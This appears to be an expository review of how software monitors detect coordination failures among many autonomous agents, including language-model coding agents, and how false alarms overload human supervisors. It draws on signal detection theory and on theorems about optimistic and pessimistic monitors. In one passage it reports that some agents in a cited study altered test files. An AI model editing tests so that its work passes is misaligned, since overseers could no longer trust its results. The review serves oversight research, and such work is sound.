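# Liberal detection of coordination problems and alert overload in the human supervision of many autonomous agents

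## Coordination problems, detectors and alerts

One person can now supervise dozens or hundreds of autonomous agents, such as robots in the field, simulated vehicles, or programs built around language models. Any agent can fail at its own job, but several can also fail together when each does its job properly and the jobs don't fit with one another. Supervisors use software to detect and report these mismatches, and somebody has to decide how much evidence the software needs before it reports one. Requiring a lot of evidence means missing real failures, while requiring little gives the supervisor a stream of false alarms.

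### Agents and the people who supervise them

An autonomous agent works in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts, observes the result and plans again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, use that loop to distinguish agents from programs that merely send a prompt to a language model, and they point out that self-driving cars and chess engines run such loops too. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". His definition is stricter and excludes a robot on a preset path. It would also exclude some machines in the older literature on robot teams, but those machines lose coordination with one another in much the same ways, so the looser definition is more useful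 here. Foster's most important point for supervision is that an agent's course of action doesn't exist until the agent generates it, so nobody can inspect it beforehand and somebody has to watch it as it happens.

A person who commands a machine gives an instruction and looks at the result, while a person who supervises agents sets goals, monitors work under way and steps in when something looks wrong. Foster thinks detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but is not with hundreds, where the problem becomes how to divide attention.

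Teams of hundreds are realistic. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, built a monitoring assistant for army units of hundreds of people, robots and vehicles spread over a wide area. Among language-model agents, Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes setting 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude to work on a shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has run hundreds of agents on a single codebase for weeks, and says that coordinating them "remains a hard problem". Such teams are still unusual outside programming. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found few that had deliberately connected their agents. Agents working for different employees could still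 run into each other through shared documents, calendars and code.

### What counts as a coordination problem

A coordination problem is a failure in how agents' actions, plans or beliefs fit together. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011) uses the example of a convoy of cars. The convoy has a coordination problem if its cars head in different directions, but not if they all keep the same heading and it leads to the wrong place.

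*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a clear recent example with two coding agents. Both start from the same code, a small service that reads prices from a database and writes them back. One agent adds a cache (a store of recent answers that saves a trip to the database) and changes the existing update function so that it clears the stored price whenever the price changes. The other agent, which can't see these changes, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. If a price of 100 is in the cache and a bulk update cuts it to 80, the next query still returns 100. Each edit is correct on its own, but the cache requires every update to clear the stored price, and the bulk function doesn't do this.

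Teammates can also end up following different plans. In one failure that Kaminka and Tambe collected, a simulated helicopter missed a waypoint and kept flying the old route after a teammate had landed to wait.

Or nobody moves at all. Agent A has locked a file and is waiting for the test server; agent B has the test server and is waiting for the file. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. The textbook version seats philosophers round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Eating takes both adjacent forks, so if everyone picks up the left fork at the same moment, nobody eats. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, put language models in the seats, with 20 to 30 runs per setting. When five philosophers moved simultaneously and exchanged no messages, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random moves gave 13%.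 (The count includes runs that simply hit the time limit.)

Those models are well behind the current ones, but the rate depended at least as much on how the task was set up as on the model. Three rounds of discussion before each move cut Gemini's rate from 90% to zero, while a single round barely helped. Seating ten philosophers instead of five also cut its rate, to 10%, so it isn't safe to assume that every coordination problem gets worse as the team grows.

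### Why a detector has to compare agents

In *DPBench*, the log of a deadlocked philosopher shows that it has picked up one fork and is waiting for the other. A philosopher who will eat two turns later has the same log. Each agent sees only the forks on either side of it, but the benchmark's test for deadlock requires checking the whole table to confirm that every fork is held and nobody has two.

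The price bug goes unnoticed in the same way. Both edits pass their own tests, and the version-control software that combines them finds no conflict because it only compares text. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), a study of code changes that agents submit for merging, distinguishes textual conflicts, where two changes overlap in the same lines, from build conflicts, where the merged program won't compile, and semantic conflicts, where it compiles but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions. The merge stops for a textual conflict but not for a semantic one. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds other conflicts that conventional tools miss, including incompatible plans, stale memories, duplicated subtasks and different readings of what the user wanted.

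Like the tools, the agents are poorly placed to detect coordination problems. In the failures that Kaminka and Tambe report, none of the agents involved noticed anything wrong. Each believed the others were coordinated with it because it had received no message to the contrary. Human observers, who could see the whole team, usually spotted the trouble quickly. Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition "distributed multi-agent state", in which the plans, reasoning and decisions sit in several agents' separate contexts and no single record holds them all. A program that checks agents one by one can therefore pass every member of a failing team.

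Careless comparison can also produce false alarms, as Xia and colleagues found. They wanted to count only the failures that appear when two edits are combined, meaning tests that pass with either edit alone and fail with both. At first they ran each single edit against only its own task's tests but ran the merged code against both sets, so an edit that broke the other task's tests by itself looked like a clash between agents. Some agents had also altered the test files. After the researchers corrected both faults, nearly all the apparent clashes disappeared. Of 834 runs on pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework, only one showed interference.

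In tasks built to provoke a clash, 105 of 108 runs produced one. Neither this figure nor the one for real changes shows the rate in everyday work, because the built tasks had clashes planted in them and the real changes had already gone through human review, which may have removed clashes. That rate matters because the rarer genuine problems are, the larger the share of a detector's reports that will be false.

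### One report, from observation to action

Suppose the owners of the price service install a detector, which is software that observes agents and decides whether to report a possible problem. It reads both edits as they arrive and finds that one introduces a cache while the other writes to the same data without clearing the cache. This is evidence of a coordination problem but not proof, because the bulk function may run only at start-up, when the cache is empty, and then the edits would not conflict. The detector scores the strength of the evidence and reports a possible problem if the score passes a set level, called the threshold.

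A report that reaches a person is an alert. Before that happens, other software can drop the report, merge it with similar ones or check it. The supervisor who receives this alert stops what she is doing, opens both edits, works out when the bulk function runs and decides whether the problem is real. If it is, she holds the merge and tells the second agent to clear the cache. If it isn't, she dismisses the alert and has lost a few minutes.

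Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the same sequence in automated factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts an operator, who can examine the data, confirm or reject the alert, and act. Operators don't always follow this sequence. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, studied air traffic controllers, who watch the same traffic as their alerting software, and found that they sometimes acted independently of an alert and sometimes received one but waited until they knew more. Someone supervising two hundred coding agents probably has little information besides the alerts, and so depends on the detector far more than a controller does.

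Whatever the person does afterwards, the detector's own decision has four possible outcomes.

| | The detector reports | The detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The problem is genuine** (the bulk update leaves old prices in the cache) | Hit | Miss |
| **The case is harmless** (the bulk update runs before the cache fills) | False alarm | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of genuine problems that the detector reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it reports. These two rates describe the whole table, because a detector that reports 90% of genuine problems misses the other 10%, and the same arithmetic applies to the harmless cases in the bottom row. A detector that reported everything would have a perfect hit rate but be useless, so the hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

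### Liberal and conservative thresholds

This vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions from noisy evidence. Much of the theory's development came from research after the Second World War on how radar and sonar operators could pick weak signals out of a cluttered background, according to Acoustics Today (2015). The mathematics came out of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote papers on ideal detectors, Spike Tanner applied them to human perception, and David Green and John Swets extended the work into a general theory of how people detect and tell apart sensory signals. The theory also draws on Gustav Fechner's 1860 proposal that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time because of random noise in the nervous system.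 On that view, a mistake can be an accurate reading of a signal that happened to come out too strong or too weak, rather than a guess.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the threshold with a memory test. People study 25 faces, then see them again mixed with 25 new ones and label each face old or new. Participant A labels 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones "old". Participant B labels 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones "old". A gets 84% of all the answers right and B gets 74%, but on the theory's simplest assumptions their memories are equally good. Old faces feel more familiar than new ones on average, but the two ranges overlap, and B needs less familiarity than A to answer "old".

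B's threshold is liberal, which means that B answers "new" only when sure the face is new. A conservative observer answers "old" only when sure the face is old. If B's threshold were as far to the conservative side of A's as it now is to the liberal side, the same memory would give 50% hits and 2% false alarms.

Changing the threshold of a detector of coordination problems also moves hits and false alarms up or down together. A liberal detector might report every write that bypasses a cache. A conservative one might report a problem only when a test of the merged program returns an old price, and so would miss clashes that no test exercised. Getting more hits without more false alarms requires better evidence or a better way of interpreting it.

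A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, while a missed deadlock can leave a whole team idle all night, so the case for a liberal setting looks strong when each alert is considered separately. But one person has to check all the alerts. Wilkins and colleagues observe that it is fairly easy to build an assistant that alerts on every possible problem, and that its user would soon ignore it. Sorkin and Woods reached a related conclusion by analysis. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the automatic monitor its best balance of detections and false alarms, but this is not the best threshold for the monitor and the human working together, because the right one depends on the operator's workload and how the operator monitors.

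A liberal setting protects against misses only while someone is examining the alerts properly, and its false alarms use up the attention needed to do that. A supervisor of many agents needs to know how low the threshold can go before the alerts she no longer has time to examine contain more real failures than the extra sensitivity caught.

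## Catching every disagreement in a team, at the price of false reports

At its most liberal setting, a detector reports a problem whenever the evidence is consistent with one. Kaminka and Tambe worked out the guarantees and drawbacks of that setting for one kind of coordination problem, in which teammates follow different plans when they should be following the same one. Their paper first appeared in 2000 and its simulations are now dated, but its main results are theorems, which hold for any team that meets their conditions.

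### Reading a plan from behaviour

Kaminka and Tambe were building synthetic helicopter pilots for a military training simulation and players for a simulated soccer league, and the agents kept failing in ways nobody had foreseen. In a preliminary count, more than 30% of the failures involved a breakdown in the relations between agents. Continuous radio contact would not have solved the problem, because the helicopters flew in hostile territory, the messages would have taken too much bandwidth, and in some of the failures the radio had broken. So Kaminka and Tambe had agents infer their teammates' plans from their movements.

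The main example has a scout and two attackers flying to a way-point, a set position on the route. On arrival, all three should switch from a plan to fly the route ("fly") to a plan to wait at the point ("wait"). Under "wait", the attackers land while the scout flies on to locate the enemy. Headquarters can also order a "halt", and then everyone lands.

The monitor is a program on board one of the attackers. It reads its own helicopter's plan directly, and for each of the other two helicopters it lists every plan that fits the observed behavior. If the other attacker is still in the air, it must be executing "fly". If it has landed, it may be executing "wait" or "halt". A scout in flight may be executing "fly" or "wait", since it moves forward under both.

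A team hypothesis assigns one plan to each agent. Suppose the monitor's own plan is "wait", the other attacker has landed and the scout is flying. Two possible plans for each teammate make four hypotheses, and only one of them has everybody on "wait". To rank hypotheses, Kaminka and Tambe define coherence:

coherence = number of agents ÷ number of distinct plans

If all three agents are on "wait", the coherence is 3 ÷ 1 = 3. If the scout is on "fly" and both attackers are on "wait", it is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. If the monitor is on "wait", the other attacker on "halt", and the scout on "fly", it is 3 ÷ 3 = 1, the lowest a team of three can have.

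The detector can choose among hypotheses by one of two rules. The optimistic rule adopts the most coherent hypothesis and reports a disagreement only if that hypothesis contains more than one plan. The pessimistic rule adopts the least coherent hypothesis, so it reports a disagreement if any hypothesis contains more than one plan. Both rules break ties at random. In signal-detection terms, the optimistic rule is conservative and the pessimistic rule is liberal. The argument for the optimistic rule is that the agents are trying to work together, so agreement should be more common than disagreement. Engineers who diagnose faulty machines often reason the same way and prefer the explanation with the fewest faults.

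### Eight arrivals at the way-point

Each of the three helicopters may or may not notice the way-point, which makes eight cases. Their plans differ in six of them. In case 1 all three notice it, and in case 8 none do, so all three fly on together, which is bad for the mission but is not a coordination problem.

| Case | Monitoring attacker | Other attacker | Scout | Genuine disagreement? | Optimistic rule | Pessimistic rule |
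|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait | wait | wait | No | Correct silence | False alarm |
| 2 | fly | wait | wait | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| 3 | wait | fly | wait | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| 4 | fly | fly | wait | Yes | Miss | Hit |
| 5 | wait | wait | fly | Yes | Miss | Hit |
| 6 | fly | wait | fly | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| 7 | wait | fly | fly | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| 8 | fly | fly | fly | No | Correct silence | False alarm |

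The optimistic rule catches four of the six disagreements and raises no false alarms. The pessimistic rule catches all six but also reports both harmless cases, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%. Because it reports at every arrival, a supervisor learns nothing from its reports.

Both rules go wrong because of the scout. In cases 1 and 5, the monitoring attacker is on "wait", the other attacker is on the ground and the scout is flying ahead. The scout is looking for the enemy in case 1 and has missed the way-point in case 5, but the two cases look the same to the monitoring attacker. Cases 4 and 8 also look the same, with all three helicopters in the air. The optimistic rule treats both cases in each pair as harmless and the pessimistic rule treats both as failures, so each rule is wrong once per pair.

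The pessimistic rule raises false alarms more often in larger teams, because it stays silent only when every teammate's behaviour has a single explanation and that explanation is the monitor's own plan. Suppose a team is perfectly coordinated, but each teammate's behaviour is ambiguous one time in ten, independently of the others. The rule would then raise a false alarm at about 65% of checks with ten teammates to watch, and at more than 99% with fifty.

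A detector can also correctly report a disagreement while misidentifying the agents' plans. In a second example, the scout finds the enemy and radios the attackers to fly out and join it (the plan "join"), but the message is lost and they stay on the ground. This time the monitor is on board the scout. Two attackers on the ground could be executing either "wait" or "halt", so the two hypotheses tie. In the experiment, the monitor chose "halt" at random, which was wrong, but it still correctly reported a disagreement because neither plan is "join".

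The explanation that came with the report could be wrong. To explain a disagreement, the software uses each plan's starting and stopping conditions to work out what an agent on that plan must believe, then looks for beliefs that contradict each other. If it misidentifies the plan, it gets the beliefs wrong too. The scout's monitor caught all three possible disagreements in this example and explained two of them correctly. A supervisor could rely on such an alert as a sign that something was wrong, but she would have to check the stated cause herself.

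### Why one monitor cannot have both guarantees

Detection is sound if it raises no false alarms and complete if it misses no failures. Kaminka and Tambe prove that the optimistic rule is sound (Theorem 1) and that the pessimistic rule is complete (Theorem 2). Both theorems require that the plans the monitor lists for each teammate always include that teammate's true plan.

The optimistic rule is sound because it reports nothing when the team agrees. Suppose every agent is on "wait". The true hypothesis is among the candidates, and no hypothesis can be more coherent. The rule therefore picks either the true hypothesis or an equally coherent one, which must also put every agent on a single plan, so it reports nothing. The pessimistic rule is complete because it reports whenever agents disagree. If two agents are on different plans, the true hypothesis contains at least two plans, and the rule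 picks either that hypothesis or one with even less agreement, so it always reports.

Theorem 3 shows that a rule cannot be both sound and complete if it chooses between hypotheses by coherence alone and always makes the same choice from the same candidates. The proof needs only a monitor, one teammate and two plans, P1 and P2. The monitor is following P1, and the teammate behaves identically under either plan.

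- If the teammate is on P1, the candidates are (P1, P1) and (P1, P2). A sound rule has to choose (P1, P1), because there is no disagreement to report.
- If the teammate is on P2, the candidates are exactly the same. A complete rule now has to choose (P1, P2).

A rule that always makes the same choice from the same candidates can't do both.

This argument depends very little on coherence, because any fixed rule that used only the monitor's view would fail in the same way. Tossing a coin wouldn't help either, since a coin that sometimes gave the right answer in one case would sometimes give the wrong answer in the other. If the monitor had a record showing that scouts rarely miss way-points, it could bet on the likelier explanation and be right more often, but it would still give case 1 and case 5 the same verdict unless it also had evidence that differed between them.

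The theorem concerns a single monitor and applies only where behaviour is ambiguous. If every plan looked different from outside, the two rules would always give the same, correct answer. The proofs cover only what Kaminka and Tambe call simple teams, in which all members share every team plan and no subteam has a joint plan of its own.

Agents are often supposed to do different things. Helicopters that hide behind a hill and pop up to shoot, for example, may have orders never to shoot two at a time, so the failure is two of them shooting at once. Kaminka and Tambe show that the guarantees are reversed in such cases, so that assuming the most agreement catches every failure and assuming the least agreement avoids false alarms. A liberal detector assumes the worst case, which depends on what the team is supposed to be doing.

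Browning, Kaminka and Veloso (2002), in *Principled Monitoring of Distributed Agents for Detection of Coordination Failure*, restate the two rules to cover all these arrangements. The designer lists the combinations of states the team is allowed to be in, and the monitor works out which combinations fit what it can see. An optimistic detector reports a failure only if none of the combinations that fit is allowed, while a pessimistic detector reports one if any of them is forbidden. The restated rules apply to teammates who should be in different but matching roles, such as scouts who advance while attackers stay back, and to teammates who should go through the same steps in a set order. The optimistic detector still never raises a false alarm and the pessimistic one still never misses a failure, so the trade-off is not specific to agreement.

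The guarantees are easier to lose when nobody can list the allowed combinations exactly. In one failure that Kaminka and Tambe describe, a helicopter misread its mission and hovered over the base while its teammates flew off. All of them were on the same team plan, so comparing team plans did not reveal the failure. The software caught it by comparing the helicopter with a teammate in the same role and finding that they were flying too differently. The amount of difference that is too much depends on the task, and Kaminka and Tambe say that such reports don't always indicate real failures and don't all matter equally.

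### Checking only where the two rules differ

One way around Theorem 3 is to run both rules at once. If the optimistic rule reports a disagreement, Theorem 1 guarantees that it is real. If the pessimistic rule reports nothing, Theorem 2 guarantees that there is no disagreement. When only the pessimistic rule reports a disagreement, the software returns "possible failure" and somebody has to find out more, for instance by asking the teammates over the radio.

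In the way-point example, the rules agree in cases 2, 3, 6 and 7, all genuine disagreements. They differ in cases 1, 4, 5 and 8, two of which are genuine disagreements. The pessimistic rule alone would need a check in all eight cases, so running both rules cuts the number of checks from eight to four without missing a disagreement. This adds little computing, because the monitor keeps only two hypotheses rather than all of them. Kaminka and Tambe care about the number of checks because verification often takes a lot of resources.

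The saving of one half assumes that the eight cases are equally common, but in operation they would not be. Case 1, in which everybody notices the way-point and does the right thing, is presumably by far the most common, and it needs a check. If 95 arrivals in 100 went to plan, the combined scheme would need at least 95 checks and the pessimistic rule alone would need 100. In this example at least one of the two rules always raises an alert, so the scheme can confirm some failures without a check but can never confirm that all is well. It would save much more in a team whose normal behaviour was unambiguous, because then the pessimistic rule would usually raise no alert either.

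Even so, the scheme separates reports that are certain to be genuine from those that might be false, which a single liberal detector doesn't do. A supervisor can act on the certain ones at once and leave the others until she or another program has time to check them.

### Choosing who does the watching

The other way around Theorem 3 is to change which agent does the monitoring. Kaminka and Tambe reran the eight way-point cases with the monitor on board the scout, using the optimistic rule, and it was right in every case. In case 5, where the attacker's monitor missed the disagreement, the scout is on "fly" and can see two attackers on the ground. Landing fits "wait" and "halt" but never "fly", so the scout's monitor can't interpret the attackers as agreeing with the scout. Moving the monitor achieved what no choice of rule could, because the attackers' behaviour differs visibly between "fly"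 and "wait" and the scout's doesn't.

The attackers are better observers than the scout when the two plans are "wait" and "halt". The scout flies under "wait" and lands under "halt", so the attackers can tell which plan it is following. The attackers land under both plans, so a scout on "wait" could not tell that they were obeying a halt order.

Kaminka and Tambe call an agent a key agent for two plans if nobody watching it could confuse the two. Formally, M(B, P) is the set of plans that fit what agent B visibly does when following plan P, and B is a key agent for P1 and P2 if M(B, P1) and M(B, P2) have no plan in common. The attackers are key agents for "fly" and "wait", and the scout is a key agent for "wait" and "halt".

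By Theorem 4, detection is both sound and complete if every pair of team plans has at least one key agent, every member of the team watches the key agents, and every member uses the optimistic rule. The team must again be simple, and the true plan must always be among the candidates. Soundness follows from Theorem 1, since no single monitor ever raises a false alarm. For completeness, suppose one agent is on plan P1 and another is on P2. If a key agent for that pair is on P1, the agent on P2 can see that the key agent's behaviour doesn't fit P2, and vice versa. If the key agent is on some third plan, its behaviour can't fit both P1 and P2, because then it would not be a key agent for them, so at least one of the two agents will notice a mismatch and report it.

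Theorem 3 still applies to each monitor separately, so any one of them may miss a disagreement that a teammate catches. If some pair of plans has no key agent, the guarantee fails, and two agents on different plans may each take the other to be in agreement. A designer can look for such pairs before the team sets out and require an explicit message at those points in the mission. Kaminka and Tambe think most teams will have few such pairs, because members usually have different roles and the roles usually look different.

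Even with perfect detection, the supervisor would get too many alerts to manage. In case 2, where one attacker flies on past the way-point, all three helicopters can see a mismatch, and each would report it. In a team of hundreds, one visible mistake could produce hundreds of correct reports of the same disagreement, which a person or a program would have to merge.

Many genuine disagreements also end without anybody's help. Kaminka and Tambe built a tool that identifies each player's plan with certainty from complete records of simulated soccer games, and measures how long a group takes to agree again after one player changes plan. Four groups of three players took between 3.65 and 6.81 ticks of the game clock on average when they could send messages, and between about 13 and 57.5 when they couldn't. A game lasts 6,000 ticks. These are all real disagreements, so a sound and complete detector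 that reported immediately would report every one. Waiting a few ticks before reporting would remove most of the brief ones, but it would also delay reports of the disagreements that last.

### From three helicopters to thousands of agents

With k possible plans and N agents, there are k^N possible combinations, and only k of them have every agent on the same plan. Four plans and twenty agents make about 1.1 trillion combinations, of which four are agreements. The original software keeps a separate list of plans for each agent, which takes few resources, but searching the combinations for the most coherent one can take time that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

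Kaminka and Bowling (2002), in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, avoid the search with an algorithm called YOYO. It keeps one plan tree for the whole team instead of one per agent, along with a chart of the subteams that shows which agents should agree with each other. When YOYO observes an agent, it marks plans in the tree as fitting or not fitting the observation. It keeps only explanations in which all the agents that should agree do, and it reports a disagreement when no such explanation is left. In their tests with 3,000 agents, YOYO took less than half a second, while the original software took between 400 and 650 seconds of computing time on the ambiguous problems. YOYO's running time grows in proportion to the number of agents.

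YOYO gains this speed by giving up information. It keeps no hypotheses that contain a disagreement, so a single monitor running it can apply only the optimistic rule. That monitor raises no false alarms but can miss failures, and it has no pessimistic answer to compare with the optimistic one. It also can't identify which agents disagree, or how many. A person supervising 3,000 agents would get a reliable report that at least one is on the wrong plan, but would still face a long search to find out which. Kaminka and Bowling note that other software would have to reconstruct the missing details.

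Lindner, Kalech and Kaminka, in *Detecting Coordination Failures by Observing Groups*, speed up the more general check against a list of allowed combinations. They imagine a shop with six staff, each in one of eight states, such as selling, guarding or taking a break. That makes 262,144 possible combinations. The designer marks the states each person may be in on a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each state, instead of listing every allowed combination. One such grid stands for 128 allowed combinations. The software marks a second grid with the states that fit what each person is visibly doing, then compares the two. If any row has no state marked in both grids, no allowed combination can explain that person's behaviour, and the software reports a failure.

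This takes 48 comparisons. It works because, within one grid, what one person may do doesn't depend on what the others choose. When it does depend on them, for example if the storekeeper may sell only while somebody else is guarding, the designer needs several grids and the software has to try each one. Lindner and colleagues claim a large saving in many cases, but not all. Their check is also optimistic, so it can miss failures.

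Theorem 4 requires every member of the team to watch all the key agents, but in a large team many of them will be out of sight or out of radio range, and faster software can't fix that. *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams* (Kaminka, 2008) proves that an agent that is not a key agent for a given pair of plans needs to watch only one that is, provided that the key agents for each pair all watch one another. A single monitor using the optimistic rule catches as much by watching just the key agents as it would by watching the whole team. Kaminka points out that that result depends on a strong assumption, which is that an agent's behaviour under two plans must either separate them completely or be consistent with both.

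The weaker condition is still hard to meet. Kaminka reconstructed who could see whom in thousands of moments from simulated soccer games. A player could typically see only two or three key agents, and the condition held about 5% of the time. He conjectured, without proof, that it would be enough for each key agent to watch, or be watched by, one other key agent, which was the case in more than 70% of the same moments. Since even a team of eleven on a small field rarely met the weaker condition, the guarantee of Theorem 4 looks out of reach most of the time for teams that rely on sight.

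An agent can become a key agent by announcing its plan to those watching it, because they can then no longer mistake that plan for another. The theorems help a designer decide which agents need to announce their plans, and when, so that the rest don't have to.

### Plans that somebody has to list beforehand

All of this work assumes that the monitor has a list of the plans an agent might follow and knows which of them the agents are supposed to share. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (2011), a related study, also uses coherence to interpret a team's behaviour only if the monitor knows which subteams carry out which plans together and when they should change plan together. This knowledge was easy to get for the helicopters, because the people who wrote the monitor had also written the pilots. Kaminka acknowledges that YOYO assumes a closed system with a manageable set of plans, and that large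 systems may need an open one, where plans change as agents come and go.

Both guarantees fail if the monitor's list of plans is incomplete. If the whole team switches to an unlisted plan, the monitor knows its own plan but can't recognise the same plan in its teammates, so even the optimistic rule falsely reports a disagreement. Even the pessimistic rule can miss a real disagreement if one agent adopts an unlisted plan and its movements happen to fit only the monitor's own plan.

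Language-model agents may not have such a list, because they work out their plans as they go. A coding agent given the same task twice may approach it differently each time. Unlike the helicopters, many of these agents write their plans down, and an accurate written plan would make its author a key agent for every pair of plans. But a detector would have to decide whether two differently worded plans are the same, and an agent may depart from what it wrote. Either problem would bring back the ambiguity, and with it the choice between assuming the best and assuming the worst.

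The argument behind Theorem 3 still applies because it doesn't depend on a list of plans. If a harmless case and a genuine failure give a detector the same evidence, it has to report both or neither. A detector that reads only the two edits to the price service is in that position. Learning when the bulk update runs would distinguish the two cases, just as moving the monitor to the scout did.

Comparing plans would not have caught that bug, because the two agents had different tasks and were supposed to follow different plans. A designer also could not have put the rule they broke on a list of allowed combinations beforehand, because the rule did not exist until one of the agents added the cache.

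## How false reports come to outnumber real ones

Most evidence separates real problems from harmless cases better than the two edits to the price service do, but the two groups usually overlap somewhat. Even with little overlap, a detector that classifies 91% of cases correctly can send its supervisor about ninety false alarms for every real problem.

### Two overlapping curves

The simplest version of signal detection theory assumes that a detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless cases and one for genuine problems. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is d' ("d-prime"). A standard deviation measures spread, and about 68% of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its average. If d' is zero, the curves coincide and the scores can't distinguish genuine problems from harmless cases. The curves overlap less as d' increases.

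If the harmless average is 0, the genuine average is d'. The false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above the threshold, and the hit rate is the share of the genuine curve above it. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give an example with d' at 2 and the threshold at 0.5, which produces 93% hits and 31% false alarms.

The calculation also works backwards, from the two rates to d':

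d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2. In the face-memory test, A's 84% and 16% give 1 − (−1) = 2, and B's 98% and 50% give 2 − 0 = 2. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) reports the same value for both.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It runs from the corner where the detector reports nothing to the corner where it reports everything. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, and only a change in d' moves it to a higher or lower one. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, as Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain in *Psychological Science Can Improve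 Diagnostic Decisions*. When d' is 3, that chance is 98%.

Real scores may not follow this model. Stanislaw and Todorov consider its assumption of equal widths particularly suspect, and some kinds of harmless cases look much more like trouble than others. The exact figures below therefore depend on the model, but the formula for precision doesn't.

### Ten problems in ten thousand checks

In an invented example, a detector makes 10,000 checks in a day, 10 of which involve genuine coordination problems. Its d' is 3, every report reaches the supervisor as an alert, and each alert takes her two minutes. The base rate of 0.1% is close to the rate Xia and colleagues found with real, already reviewed code changes (one clash in 834 runs).

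With a conservative threshold of 3, the hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 0.135%. The supervisor gets 5 real problems and about 13 false alarms, which take about 37 minutes to review. A liberal threshold of about 1.36 raises the hit rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 8.8%. She then gets an average of 9.5 real problems and about 876 false alarms, which take about 30 hours to review. Finding the extra 4.5 problems takes more than six additional hours of review per problem.

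An error rate of 8.8% sounds modest, but it applies to 9,990 harmless cases, while the 95% applies to only 10 genuine ones. The share of reports that are genuine is

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The top line is the share of all checks that produce a correct report, and the bottom line is the share that produce any report. Precision is 27% at the conservative threshold and 1.1% at the liberal one.

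If one check in five involved a real problem, the same liberal detector would have a precision of 73%. Some conflicts between agents may be that common. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* replayed merges between code changes that were open at the same time and found textual conflicts in about 20% of pairs from the same agent product and about 42% of pairs from different products. According to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), the combined rate for all pairs should not be treated as an estimate for all agent code, because the sample deliberately included far more pairs from different products than occur naturally. But supervisors need a detector mainly for the conflicts that merge software lets through, which seem to be much rarer.

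Precision measured on a test set with many failures is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of about 97% or more on a set of runs of which 87% had failed, and calculates that precision would fall to 25% if one run in twenty failed and to 6% if one in a hundred did.

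### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

If a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. This is because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. People who see that the test is 99% accurate tend to assume that a positive result is 99% likely to be right, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

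*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same reasoning to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small site with a few tens of workstations, one security officer and a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so he counted ten records as one event. That gives 100,000 events a day, including two intrusions.

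Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if its false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, it would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited by its ability to avoid flagging harmless events, and that designers should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect rather than with the number of harmless events. When he plotted published test results, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed.

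He acknowledged that his base rate was a guess, but later evidence from security work points the same way. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Since this is a percentage of alerts rather than of all events, the precision was about one in ten thousand.

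Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions. Teams of agents have the same difficulty if the amount of activity to check grows faster than the number of genuine problems.

### The threshold that costs least

Low precision alone doesn't justify raising the threshold. If missing a real problem would be bad enough, ninety false alarms may be worth accepting to avoid it.

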